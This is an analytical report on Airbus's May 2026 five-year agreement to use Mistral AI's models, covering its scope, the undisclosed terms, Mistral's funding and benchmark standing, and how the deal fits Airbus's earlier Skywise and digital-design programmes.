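# Airbus's five-year contract to use Mistral AI technology

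## Airbus, Mistral AI and what was announced in May 2026

On 28 May 2026 Airbus, the European manufacturer of airliners, helicopters, military aircraft and satellites, announced an agreement to use the artificial intelligence (AI) of Mistral AI, a French company then three years old. Airbus gets Mistral's software and help from its experts for work ranging from writing technical documents to recognising objects from an aircraft in flight. According to press reports, the agreement lasts five years. Neither company has disclosed its value.

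### The two companies

Airbus has more than 180 sites around the world, according to its page *Europe's largest aerospace company*. It had 165,294 employees at the end of 2025 and revenue of €73.4 billion for the year, according to its annual results, published in February (Airbus, 2026). The commercial aircraft business had revenue of €52.6 billion from services and the delivery of 793 aircraft, including 607 from the A320 family of short- and medium-haul jets. The helicopter business made 392 deliveries and had revenue of €9.0 billion. The third business, Airbus Defence and Space, had revenue of €13.4 billion. Its three branches are Air Power, Space Systems and Connected Intelligence.

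Airbus also does military work outside Defence and Space. It classed €14.2 billion of its 2025 revenue as defence, which is more than Defence and Space's total revenue, including satellites. Some of the defence revenue must therefore come from elsewhere in the group, including from military helicopters. This matters when reading press accounts of the agreement, because some leave out one business or another.

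Airbus has more orders than it can quickly fill. It aims to deliver about 870 commercial aircraft in 2026 and had delivered 547 by the end of September, as ATC News' *Airbus reports Nine-Month 2026 results* (2026) shows. It had another 9,310 on order, nearly eleven years of work at the 2026 target rate. That is a good reason to want faster engineering and paperwork, but AI will not fix the shortage of Pratt & Whitney engines, which Airbus blamed for much of the delay in its A320 ramp-up.

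Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in April 2023. Mensch is chief executive, Lample chief science officer and Lacroix chief technology officer. According to its company profile, Mistral had its first employee in June 2023 and its hundredth in September 2024. By the day of the Airbus announcement it had about 1,000, Mensch told Bloomberg.

Mistral AI began with language models, the kind of AI that writes text, and now also sells most of what a large customer needs around them. Its website offers Studio for building and running AI applications, Forge for training custom models, the assistant Vibe for carrying out long tasks, and AI Cloud for renting computing power. The same site carries the company's September 2026 funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Vibe is partly a renamed older product. It replaced the company's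 chat assistant, Le Chat, in May, according to Futurum Group's *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI*.

Mistral already had experience in defence and space. It lists the French defence ministry and the European Space Agency (ESA) among the organisations it works with, and it offers defence customers "air-gapped" systems, which have no network link to the outside. ESA (2026) named two existing projects when it signed a letter of intent with Mistral in September: Orbit, a secure assistant for engineers, and EVE (Earth Virtual Expert), a specialised system from the agency's Φ-lab.

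### The announcement

The news came out on the day of Mistral's first annual conference, the AI Now Summit, at the Carrousel du Louvre in Paris. Mistral launched "Mistral for Industrial Engineering" there, a product that combines AI models of physical behaviour, such as airflow, with engineering expertise and robotics. It draws on Emmi AI, an Austrian company that Mistral had bought the same month. The carmaker BMW and the French electricity company EDF featured alongside Airbus.

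Airbus's press release (Airbus, 2026) included one written statement from each company. Catherine Jestin, Airbus's executive vice president for digital, said that with Mistral's models and the "made-to-measure support" of its experts, Airbus was "building the foundations" for its present and future products. Lacroix said that the two companies "will deploy" Mistral's technology to speed up innovation, help improve flight safety and serve customers better. Mistral's made-to-measure support may prove scarcer than its models. In September Mistral said it was supporting more than 125 large enterprises, which works out to about eight employees of all kinds for each, based on its May headcount.

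Airbus listed four areas of work:

- Industrial operations. The main example is automating the production of technical documents for commercial aircraft and helicopters.
- Engineering and design. AI-driven simulation would help to optimise the design of parts, and engineers would get help on request during development, testing and certification, the formal approval by an aviation authority that an aircraft or system meets safety rules.
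- Next-generation products. Airbus is exploring edge AI, models that run on board an aircraft or spacecraft, for tasks such as automatic object recognition.
- Sovereign defence applications. These include a coding assistant for military software and help with cyber investigation, on highly secure computers at the customer's own sites.

Airbus described the third area, on-board models, less firmly than the others. It wrote of "exploring" models that "could" help crews understand their surroundings. In document work and engineering support, people can check a draft before anyone acts on it, and a company can test the tools in an office, but an on-board system has to work in flight.

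### Differing accounts of scope and progress

Airbus named four fields in its release: commercial aircraft, helicopters, defence and space. It said the agreement also extends to "critical, highly confidential and military aerospace applications". *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), Mistral AI's own account of the day, lists the same four fields.

The news agencies gave shorter lists. *Mistral signs Airbus and BMW as it brings AI to manufacturing*, by Bloomberg's Berthelot and Mackenzie, named commercial aircraft, helicopters and space. Agence France-Presse (AFP) named defence, space and helicopter manufacturing. Together, the two lists cover everything on Airbus's own, and neither agency reported that Airbus had excluded a business. The agencies most likely shortened the list, perhaps partly because defence and space form a single division at Airbus. The full list of four fields is the one to use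 because both parties to the contract give it.

A later report makes the scope of the defence work slightly less clear. According to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026), published on 17 November, Airbus is extending the cooperation to cybersecurity (*décliner* here means to roll out in a new form, not to refuse). La Lettre described the May agreement as one in aeronautics. But Airbus had already listed cyber investigation in May, so the November step could be a new field, an expansion of the old one, or the start of work Airbus had already planned.

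The companies' accounts of their progress are harder to reconcile. Airbus wrote of "potential areas for collaboration, some of which have already begun", without saying which. Mistral AI (2026) went further in a post on X that day, announcing AI solutions for aerospace, automotive, energy and physics, followed by the words "Deployed in production at" and the names of Airbus, BMW and EDF. In software, "in production" means that people rely on a system for their real work rather than testing it in a pilot.

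Mistral claimed less in its longer texts. In its account of the summit, the company said it was "implementing" AI at Airbus and that the partnership "will expand" across the four fields. Its customer page, *Mistral helps Airbus advance trusted AI from design to flight* (2026), is dated six days before the announcement. It describes the collaboration in general terms and mentions no results, number of users or finished system. Bloomberg's reporters called Airbus a new customer.

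The post may still be true in a narrow sense. If some work had begun by May, one tool could already have been in daily use somewhere in a group of 165,000 people. That would be enough to justify the phrase, but nobody has said what the tool was. The post is not evidence that Mistral's models were in use in all four areas, or that Airbus engineers were relying on Mistral's new simulation models.

The technology site The Next Web, in *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF*, called Airbus a launch customer for the simulation product but noted that Mistral had not disclosed the scope of deployment. It also left open whether the product would replace Airbus's own AI programmes or run alongside them as a pilot. ActuIA, in *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026), said the companies had given no deployment timelines. After the announcement, Pooja Narayan, Airbus's "AI fast track"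 lead, told Dubois, in *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*, that the company expected advances in maintenance documents and in assistance to pilots in flight.

### Language models and related terms

A language model is a neural network trained on text, and often on code and images, that produces text in answer to a request. The software splits the request into fragments, each a word or part of a word, and the network computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An engineer could give such a model rough notes on replacing a hydraulic pump and get back a draft procedure in numbered steps. This process doesn't include looking up how tightly to fasten the bolts, so the draft may contain a plausible but wrong torque figure.

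The network's output depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, has about seven billion of them. Weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. A helicopter maintenance team at a remote base could therefore use an assistant with no connection to Mistral. One of Mistral's selling points is its "open-weight" models, whose weights it publishes for others to download.

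Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own data, which changes the model's weights. Airbus might fine-tune a model on several thousand approved maintenance procedures so that new drafts follow the same layout and vocabulary. Fine-tuning works better for teaching style than facts, because the model will not reflect a revised manual until someone retrains it.

For facts that change, engineers more often use retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a document store and gives them to the model to answer from. If a mechanic asks about a landing-gear fault on a particular A320, the software searches the current manuals and gives the model the best-matching pages along with the question. When Airbus revises a page, it only has to replace that page in the store. The search is the weak point, because if it returns the page for a different version of the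 aircraft, the model may give a fluent answer that does not apply to the mechanic's aircraft.

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions toward a goal. After a designer replaces a bracket, an agent might find every document that cites the old part number, draft the corrections, run a formatting check and send the batch to a human reviewer. Small error rates compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never catches its own mistakes, will finish a twenty-step job without error about two times in three.

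On-premises software runs on computers that the customer owns or controls, in its own buildings. Airbus plans this for its military coding assistant, so that the source code the assistant reads need not leave the site. The alternative for sensitive work is a trusted cloud, which is computing rented from a provider chosen for its legal and technical protection against outsiders gaining access or cutting off service. *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026) reported Airbus's choice of one such provider in July.

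Digital sovereignty is the ability to use and control data and software without depending on a foreign company or government. For example, a European military aircraft programme would have sovereignty over its design assistant if its engineers could keep using it after a foreign government ordered that country's cloud companies to cut them off. Mistral divides sovereignty into four kinds of control: data that stays within the organisation, models the customer can adapt, computing that is private and predictable, and running systems the customer can audit. A customer can have some of these without the others. ActuIA pointed out that even Mistral's own data centres depend on chips from the American company Nvidia.

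## What the contract gives Airbus and what is undisclosed

Five terms of the contract are public: its length, the licences, the choice of where the models run, access to Mistral's researchers and some influence over its product plans. The price and nearly all the other terms are undisclosed.

### The five-year term

Airbus's press release did not include the length of the agreement. Berthelot and Mackenzie reported a five-year contract the same day, AFP gave the same term, and Quartz repeated it. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, confirmed it on stage with Mensch at the Paris Air Forum on 22 June 2026, in a session broadcast by La Tribune Événements. According to an English transcript, *Airbus and Mistral AI* (2026), Faury said Airbus had settled on five years and added that "5 years in AI isn't eternity, but not far". The transcript is a translation with some garbled names, so the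 wording is approximate, but the five-year figure is clear.

Faury did not say when the five years began or whether Airbus can leave early. If they began at the signing, they end in May 2031. That is a long commitment to a three-year-old company, but Faury said Airbus had already been working with Mistral for a year, perhaps longer. Bloomberg's description of Airbus as a new customer is therefore accurate only in that the contract was new.

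### What Airbus gets

Airbus is buying licences for everything Mistral sells, so a design office and a helicopter support desk could each start using a tool without negotiating a separate purchase. How widely Airbus can use the tools depends on the number of users and the amount of use the licences cover, and Airbus disclosed neither. It also depends on whether "full" includes products that did not exist in May. Mistral released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October, and a buyer signing for five years would want such releases included at a known price.

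Airbus wrote that it can run the models on-premises, in a trusted cloud or anywhere else that suits it "and its customers". The inclusion of customers could prove valuable because a maintenance assistant is worth more if Airbus can install it at an airline, which normally requires the right to pass a licence on. Quartz listed aircraft and spacecraft among the permitted locations, though Airbus is only exploring that use.

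Using this freedom requires a lot of hardware. Large 4 has a trillion weights, and at one byte each the weights alone fill a terabyte of memory, so even one copy needs a large server full of AI chips. The Mistral contract apparently does not cover all of this computing. Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported in July that Airbus had signed a separate multi-year agreement with Scaleway, partly to support the tools it was developing with Mistral.

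Airbus also wrote that the partnership "guarantees" access to Mistral's leading researchers. In more practical terms, Mensch said at the forum that Mistral sends people to work full-time with a customer's specialists on a few chosen topics over several quarters. Jestin, Airbus's digital chief, calls these groups "pizza teams" of three experts from Mistral, three from Airbus and three from the business concerned, according to a remark in *Airbus and Mistral AI*. The remark appears under Mensch's name but reads like the moderator's. Ten such teams would take thirty Mistral employees, about 3% of its workforce in May. A careful buyer would want their number and seniority in writing, because a researcher who trains models does a different job from an engineer who connects one to a parts database.

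Influence over product plans is the vaguest of the five terms. It could mean a regular meeting at which Airbus asks for models that read engineering drawings better, or a right to have certain features built by a certain date. A veto is unlikely, because Mistral has more than 125 large customers to satisfy, as well as shareholders that run factories. Airbus will probably have the most influence where it wants the same things as those customers and shareholders, such as models of physical behaviour, and the least on needs specific to aviation, such as certification.

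### What neither company has disclosed

Because the price is undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell whether the contract covers a group-wide rollout or a handful of projects. Minimum spending matters just as much, since a large guaranteed minimum would keep Airbus paying even if the tools disappointed. Without a minimum, the contract would mostly set prices for whatever Airbus chose to buy. It is also unclear who is paying for the development work. Faury said that Mistral was putting "a lot of human and financial resources" into a joint work plan. A supplier that shares the cost usually wants something in return, perhaps the right to reuse what it learns.

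Faury mentioned that Airbus works with other partners on AI, so it has not promised to use Mistral for everything. It could still have agreed to exclusivity in one field, such as technical documents. Neither company has said whether Mistral may sell Boeing a tool it built with Airbus.

It is harder to guess who owns the fine-tuned models. The weights of a model fine-tuned on Airbus's procedures combine Mistral's work with decades of Airbus's knowledge. The contract could give those weights to Airbus, or let Mistral keep them and license them to Airbus. Ownership matters most for models that predict airflow or stress, since Mistral trains these with customers and needs their historical data to do so, according to Mensch. If Airbus owns a model of its wing, it can take the model to another supplier; otherwise, it may have to license it from Mistral.

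Airbus and Mistral have also not disclosed whether Mistral may use Airbus's documents, or its engineers' corrections, to improve the models it sells to other customers. Mensch said Mistral's platform runs on the customer's own infrastructure so that critical data and intellectual property stay there. This technical setup is reassuring, but it is not a contractual ban on such use, and Mensch's statement leaves open what counts as critical.

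Mistral could also fail or be bought. Its practice of publishing weights solves part of the problem. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, argued that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". Airbus could keep running its copy of Large 4 after a bankruptcy, but it would get no further updates, and it could lose any custom model that only Mistral held. Buyers of critical software often use escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy and releases it if the supplier collapses. They may also ask for a right to leave the contract if the supplier is bought. That right would matter to a maker of military aircraft, but neither company has said whether Airbus has it.

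Liability for errors could involve much larger sums than the licences. If a reviewer missed a wrong torque figure in a maintenance manual, Airbus, as the publisher, would have to answer to the airline and the aviation authority. Whether it could recover anything from Mistral would depend on the contract. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, which would cover little of the loss if an airline had to ground a fleet. Faury said that people would validate the documents and tests would check them. That is the right safeguard, and it also means that Airbus's own staff have the last chance to catch a mistake.

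Airbus and Mistral AI also haven't disclosed how Airbus can end the contract. Faury expects some of the chosen projects to fail, so Airbus needs to be able to stop one without ending the rest. If it leaves, it also needs to keep its fine-tuned weights, its test cases and the software that links the models to its databases. Mistral AI wrote in September that its customers "are never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". Public weights make that partly true, but after five years Airbus would find it much easier to take the weights than to replace hundreds of connections to its own systems and change the habits of the people using them.

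Later news has not provided the missing details. The Scaleway agreement in July concerned hosting, and in November La Lettre reported an extension to cybersecurity.

### A sense of scale

Mistral's contract with CMA CGM, a shipping group based in Marseille, is the best comparison that has a published value. Reuters' *Shipping giant CMA CGM and French AI startup target customer service* (2025) confirms that the contract is worth €100 million over five years. It covers customer service in shipping and logistics, and fact-checking at the group's French media businesses. It also resembles the Airbus agreement in how the work is done, since Mistral was to send a dedicated team to CMA CGM's headquarters, according to Sifted. CMA CGM's chairman, Rodolphe Saadé, declined to give a target for the return on the investment.

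The comparison has two weaknesses. CMA CGM is an investor in Mistral, as Sifted also noted, so it had reasons to sign that an ordinary customer would not have. Offshore Energy's *CMA CGM to transform shipping, logistics activities through generative AI* describes the partnership as "supported by a €100 million investment", a figure that might include CMA CGM's own staff and computers as well as fees to Mistral.

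As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose Airbus were paying Mistral the same amount. That would be €20 million a year, or 2% of the €1 billion in revenue that Mistral is aiming for in 2026. If all that revenue came from Mistral's 125 or so large customers, they would pay about €8 million each on average, so Airbus would be an important customer with some influence on product plans. The sum would be only about 0.03% of Airbus's 2025 revenue, or €10 a month per employee. The real price could be several times higher or lower, but even a contract that mattered a great deal to Mistral might hardly show in Airbus's accounts.

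Mistral's other industrial contracts are less useful for working out Airbus's terms. BMW signed on the same day as Airbus and did not disclose its terms either. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, works with Mistral on its designs and machines, but it also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025, so its contract is tied to its shareholding. Airbus is not among the investors that Mistral named in September. Unless Airbus bought shares at some other time, the contract is its only leverage over Mistral.

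### Mistral as a supplier until 2031

Mistral looks unlikely to run out of money soon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the company raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier. Its income is less certain, because the €1 billion for 2026 is a target, which Mensch gave in May as a minimum. OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter alone, roughly five times Mistral's target for the whole year, according to a report by The Information that Berthelot and Mackenzie cited.

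Mensch told Bloomberg that Mistral expects capital expenditure of about €10 billion over the next few years, mostly on data centres, and aims for one gigawatt of capacity by 2030. Its last two funding rounds raised a total of €4.7 billion. Unless its profits grow very quickly, Mistral will have to borrow or sell more shares well before the Airbus contract ends, and investors may be less enthusiastic about AI by then.

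More share sales could also change who owns Mistral. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the September round, with PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. The European Commission set up the fund to help large technology companies raise money without going abroad. The French public investment bank Bpifrance also took part, as did American investors including Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and BlackRock. Mistral is French and has European public money behind it, but its shareholders are international, and the funding announcement did not give their stakes. A defence customer therefore has good reason to want a change-of-control clause.

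Model quality is the weakest part of the case for Mistral. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the October preview of Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China, but that it trailed open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. After Mistral trained it for three more weeks, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%, level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Nolan noted that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

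The gap is wider on general ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists the finished Large 4 at 26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of an ActuIA article. The title refers to a change in October, when Artificial Analysis moved the index to tests that mostly have private questions or secret answers. The preview of Large 4 lost 13 points and other open models lost similar amounts, while Opus 5.5's score held steady. One likely reason is that the open models had done well partly on familiar questions. This is bad news for Airbus, because its manuals and design files are very unfamiliar to the models.

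In blind code comparisons that Mistral published with the weights, graders preferred Large 4 to each of three Chinese models but chose Opus 5.5 over it 78% of the time. Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but it scored 51% on the main cybersecurity index in the same announcement, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 57%. However, it refused more malicious requests than the other open models Mistral tested.

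LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called running costs the biggest flaw of the model's preview version, which cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. The finished version is more economical, using 47% fewer tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) than GLM-5.3 on coding tasks.

Mensch said in October that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American leaders, as reported in Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Mistral's gain of thirteen points in three weeks on one test shows that it can improve quickly. But 26 against 58 is a large gap to close in a few months, and the American companies will keep improving too. Stock said Mistral had trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". The smaller cluster makes the result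 more impressive and also helps explain the gap.

A weaker model may be good enough to draft a maintenance task from pages a search has already found, with an engineer checking the result. A model's weakness will matter more in long coding tasks, where an agent has to get many steps right alone. Airbus also has fewer alternatives than the rankings suggest. Chinese models would be hard to justify in European military work, and Airbus could lose access to American ones at short notice. In June, less than a month after Airbus signed, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks.

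### Whether five years is too long

The best argument for a long contract is that much of the work is slow. Mensch said customers could see gains in operations within one or two quarters, but that design takes longer because a company has to change how it works. It is also worth keeping a Mistral engineer who has spent a year learning how Airbus identifies parts and tracks design changes. Long projects are normal at Airbus, whose A320 will reach the 40th anniversary of its first flight in February 2027.

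Faury gave another reason. After ChatGPT appeared, Airbus tried too many uses of generative AI at once and, Faury thought, spent more than it gained. A long partnership with one supplier is a way to force a large company to choose a few projects and finish them. The outcome is still uncertain, and Faury said in June that there were no productivity gains yet.

The case against the contract is that nobody knows which company will have the best models in 2028, let alone 2031. Large 4's position among open models changed within a month. If Mistral falls further behind, Airbus's engineers could be using a worse assistant than their competitors. The more custom software Airbus has built around Mistral's models, the more it will cost to switch.

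Five years therefore seems reasonable for the people and the integration work, but too long for any particular model. Airbus could keep the people and integration work for the full term and still change models if the contract lets it use another company's model in the tools it builds with Mistral. Mensch has described the platform as portable between sets of computers, but neither company has said whether Airbus may also replace the model.

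## Airbus's digital programmes before the contract

Airbus had spent about a decade connecting its data before it signed with Mistral. Its Skywise platform gathers data from aircraft in service, and its Digital Design, Manufacturing and Services (DDMS) programme links the design of an aircraft to its production and support. In 2023, a company-wide group began looking for uses of generative AI. Mistral's models will depend on this work and may compete with parts of it.

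### Skywise

Airbus launched Skywise in 2017 with Palantir, an American data-analysis company that had worked with Airbus since 2015. According to Airbus (2017), airlines supply Skywise with work orders, spare-parts use, component data, fleet configurations, sensor readings and flight schedules. Airbus added records that airlines already shared with it but were stored on isolated servers, such as pilot reports, parts replacements and service bulletins (a manufacturer's instructions for inspecting or modifying aircraft already in use).

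The best-known use is predictive maintenance. An airline with twenty A320s may see a particular valve fail once in two years, too rarely to learn the warning signs. Data from thousands of aircraft might show that the valve closes more slowly in the weeks before it fails, so the airline could replace it overnight instead of cancelling a flight. According to Airbus, the prediction models come from the company and three partners, Delta TechOps, GE Digital and Liebherr.

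Skywise has about 12,000 connected aircraft, according to Airbus, and more than 50,000 users, according to Palantir. These figures show that it is popular, but not how many breakdowns it has prevented. The best figure for the value of combining data comes from the factories. An Airbus manager told the consultancy BCG that merging data from 14 SAP systems, which manufacturers use to track orders, stock and money, had cut "nonquality" by up to 30% during a production ramp-up. Nonquality roughly means defects and the work of fixing them, and "up to" suggests that 30% was the best case.

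Airbus is still expanding Skywise. On 1 April 2026 it merged the platform with Navblue, its flight-operations software subsidiary, to form a new company, also named Skywise, with about 750 employees (Airbus, 2026). The new company covers flight operations, maintenance and work on the ground between flights, including for fleets from other manufacturers (Airbus, 2026). Three weeks later the American airline JetBlue signed up for the new company's maintenance product for its A320-family and A220 aircraft (Airbus, 2026). Palantir remains the technology supplier under a multi-year renewal announced in February.

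### Digital Design, Manufacturing and Services

DDMS starts much earlier in an aircraft's life. It is meant to provide what Airbus calls digital continuity. If an engineer changes a door hinge, the factory and the writers of the maintenance manual should get the change without anyone retyping it.

*Digital Twin vision at Airbus* (Ferrogalini, 2025) puts the digital twin at the centre of Airbus's digital programme. A digital twin is a computer model of a product that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. The data comes from design, production and service, and Airbus uses digital twins for products ranging from military drones and helicopters to the A320 and A350 (Airbus, 2025). On the A320 family, Airbus collects 3D data on a "master" model to spot quality problems and to shorten lead times when an airline orders several aircraft, according to FLYING's *Airbus Is Using Software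 to Make Digital Twins of Its Aircraft*.

The main software supplier is the French company Dassault Systèmes, which signed a five-year agreement with Airbus in February 2019 for its 3DEXPERIENCE platform, as AirInsight reported. They extended the partnership in late 2024. Under the extension, 3DEXPERIENCE will manage the design, production and support data of all new Airbus aircraft and helicopters, civil and military, for more than 20,000 users, according to Digital Engineering's *Dassault Systèmes and Airbus Extend Partnership* (2025). Airbus therefore had a precedent for a five-year software agreement.

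Results are harder to find for DDMS than for Skywise. Airbus' *Preparing the next generation of aircraft* lists aims, such as lower costs and shorter development, and names the long-range A321XLR as one of the programme's projects, but it contains no measured savings. A vendor's case study, *Airbus*, reports that A350 engineers using Dassault Systèmes' software halved the time needed to update installation plans, and that design change requests from manual 2D drawings fell by 25%. These figures are weak evidence about DDMS as a whole because the vendor chose them and they concern particular tasks.

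It may also be too early to judge. The A321XLR is a new version of an existing aircraft, so its engineers inherited a lot of older data. An all-new airliner would be a much better test, but Airbus has not launched one since the A350. DDMS continues, and Airbus's *Developing a digital ecosystem* presents it as the company-wide programme, while Airbus explores AI "in tandem".

### The generative AI group of 2023

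The working group was responsible for bringing language models into the company and writing the rules for using them. Airbus wrote that in less than a year it had identified 600 possible uses, including engineering assistants, contract analysis, recruitment tools and cyber threat analysis.

That is at least 50 a month, far more than a company could test properly. The number reflects enthusiasm, but Airbus has not said how many of the 600 reached daily use. This helps explain Faury's later view that Airbus had tried too many things at once.

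One early experiment was meant to help after-sales teams answer customers faster. Another was a chatbot for the instructions that factory workers follow to build an aircraft. A worker could ask it which torque spanner to use for an operation instead of paging through documents on a tablet. Fabrice Valentin, then head of AI and advanced analytics, thought generative AI was unlikely to design Airbus products from scratch but promising for handling complex technical documents. Jestin warned that large-scale deployment would take time in some areas because of aviation rules.

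In November 2025, *Transforming Product Development with AI* (Weimer, 2025) presented four examples of Airbus's AI assistants: for writing structural repair manuals, answering queries about aircraft in service, searching airframe documentation and checking seat specifications. All four involve finding or writing technical text. Dubois reported that Narayan named maintenance documents among the first areas where Airbus expects progress with Mistral, so at least part of the contract continues work that Airbus began about three years earlier. It is unclear whose language models the older assistants use.

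### One part in three sets of records

Suppose a support engineer asks an assistant: "Has the design of this aircraft's left fuel pump changed since we delivered it, and have other pumps from the same batch failed?" The answer is spread over three sets of records, which might look like this:

| Record | How it identifies the pump | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Design database | Part number 7421, version C | Drawings, approved changes, aircraft it fits |
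| Factory system | Serial number 55860 | Batch, aircraft and date of installation |
| Airline's maintenance log | "Fuel pump, left inner" | Faults, removals and replacements |

A plain text search could return the drawing of one pump and the failures of another, and the model might combine them.

To get it right, the software has to start with the aircraft and find the serial number of the pump that the factory installed. It then checks the airline's log in case someone has replaced the pump. It uses the serial number to find the part number and then the design changes, and the batch to find the other aircraft that need checking. Each step requires the two systems involved to share an identifier, or a table that matches their identifiers. The language model can turn the question into lookups and write up the results, but it can't recover a link that nobody recorded.

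The manager who spoke to BCG said, for example, that Airbus had reduced the time needed to fix fuel pumps by combining data from aircraft in operation, its customer-support knowledge and its engineering database.

Weimer's slides show how Airbus tries to create such links across the company. Airbus defines "business objects", shared descriptions of the things its staff work with, including their synonyms and their connections to other objects. An index records which dataset holds the information about each object. If a part is a business object, an assistant can look up where its drawings and production records are, even if two departments give it different names.

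In McKinsey's *Digitalizing operations at Airbus*, Delphine Bazaud, Airbus's head of industrial supply chain and digital operations, said that some of its digital tools overlapped or drew on different data. Airbus still had several SAP platforms and wanted to remove some. Because final assembly lines in Germany, France, China and the United States all build the same family of aircraft, Bazaud also wanted to avoid having "three or four different ways" to analyse missing parts.

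Language models could help with the tidying by reading thousands of maintenance logs, far faster than a person could, and suggesting that "fuel pump, left inner" is probably part 7421. Someone still has to confirm the match, because a wrong one would affect every later answer about that pump. So Mistral's models might speed up the DDMS work as well as depend on it, but Airbus can't expect good answers about parts across the whole company until much more of that work is done.

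### The suppliers Airbus keeps

Software from Palantir, Dassault Systèmes and SAP holds most of the data that an engineering assistant would need. Airbus has announced no plan to replace any of it with Mistral's technology. Airbus is changing where some of the software runs, partly because SAP now develops new features only for the cloud, as Techzine's *Airbus wants to migrate critical apps to sovereign European cloud* noted. Scaleway won the hosting work in July.

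Airbus relies on Google's office software and, to a shrinking extent, Microsoft's. In 2018 it decided to move 130,000 employees from Microsoft Office to Google's tools within 18 months, according to iTnews' *Airbus ditches Microsoft Office for Google*. By November 2025, just over two-thirds of its 150,000 employees had fully moved. The finance department still needed Excel because some of its spreadsheets had 20 million cells, too many for Google Sheets, according to a report from The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Seven Years Later, Airbus is Still Trying To Kick Its Microsoft Habit* (2025). Jestin called the original timetable "extremely ambitious".

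This suggests that Mistral's technology may not be in use throughout Airbus by 2031. Adding an assistant is easier than taking away a spreadsheet, but the last departments to adopt a tool often have good reasons for resisting it.

Airbus has also taken on a new American partner for AI since May. In November 2026 it announced TerraShield, a project with IBM's German subsidiary to develop AI for analysing satellite images, according to BFM Bourse's *Airbus et IBM s'associent pour développer une IA*. IBM had already worked with ESA on TerraMind, a model trained on more than nine million samples of eight kinds of data, including radar and optical images from Europe's Sentinel satellites. TerraShield may build on TerraMind, but this is a guess based on their similar names.

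The Mistral agreement also covers space and automatic object recognition, so Airbus could presumably have given Mistral the work. Airbus went to IBM instead, about six months after signing with Mistral, which is good evidence that it does not rely only on Mistral, even for AI in space.

### Where Mistral fits among them

Mistral's technology looks like an addition to Airbus's existing systems. An assistant for engineers would need Mistral's models, the fleet data in Palantir's platform and the designs in Dassault Systèmes' platform. Palantir's renewal announcement mentions offering AI functions "with multiple LLMs" (large language models), so Airbus might be able to use a Mistral model inside Skywise, although neither company has announced this.

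Mistral's technology has some overlap with products from Google and Dassault Systèmes. Google builds its Gemini assistant into its office tools, and Dassault Systèmes has promised Airbus "AI-powered generative experiences" in 3DEXPERIENCE. Dassault Systèmes also sells simulation software, the field in which Mistral's physics AI works. Mistral's models are unlikely to replace that software, since a surrogate model needs simulation results to learn from. The language models behind Airbus's existing assistants are easier to replace, and an engineer asking about a repair manual may not notice the change.

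Airbus has reason to prefer Mistral for sensitive work. It plans to use the technology in military applications and certified aviation systems, where it wants European partners to handle intellectual property, research and confidential data, Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported. The extension to cybersecurity that La Lettre reported in November is consistent with this preference. The contract also extends beyond sensitive work to technical documents for airliners, many of which airlines and repair shops around the world already read.

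### Continuity or a turn to Europe

The contract can be read as the next step in the strategy behind Skywise and DDMS. Airbus first collected its data, then began to link it, and now wants models that can use it. The choice of early projects supports this reading, since Airbus was already building assistants for repair manuals and technical queries before May. The Palantir renewal also supports it. Going by Faury's dates, Airbus was probably already working with Mistral when it renewed, so it did not treat the two companies as alternatives.

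The other reading is that Airbus is turning towards European suppliers. It announced deals with Mistral in May and Scaleway in July. In June, Airbus Defence and Space signed a memorandum with four German companies for a satellite surveillance system, which Airbus (2026) promoted as "independent of non-European dependencies". Three announcements in under two months are unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since Airbus gave sovereignty as a reason each time.

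Still, "European turn" overstates the change. Much of Airbus's engineering and factory software already came from Dassault Systèmes and SAP, both European, long before anyone at Airbus talked about Mistral. Airbus has also kept most of its American suppliers. It kept Palantir, with an option to move Skywise to a sovereign cloud, which suggests that for civil data it cares more about where the software runs than about who wrote it. TerraShield is harder to reconcile with a European turn, unless Airbus considers IBM's German subsidiary local enough.

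Most of what Airbus wants Mistral to do follows from its strategy of joining up data, and it chose Mistral partly for reasons of sovereignty. Its preference for European suppliers is much stronger in defence than elsewhere. Palantir's next renewal will be a better test of that preference than the Mistral contract was, because replacing Palantir would mean moving more than 50,000 users to another platform. Airbus would only do that if it had decided that civil data also needed a European supplier.

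## Where the models run and who can cut them off

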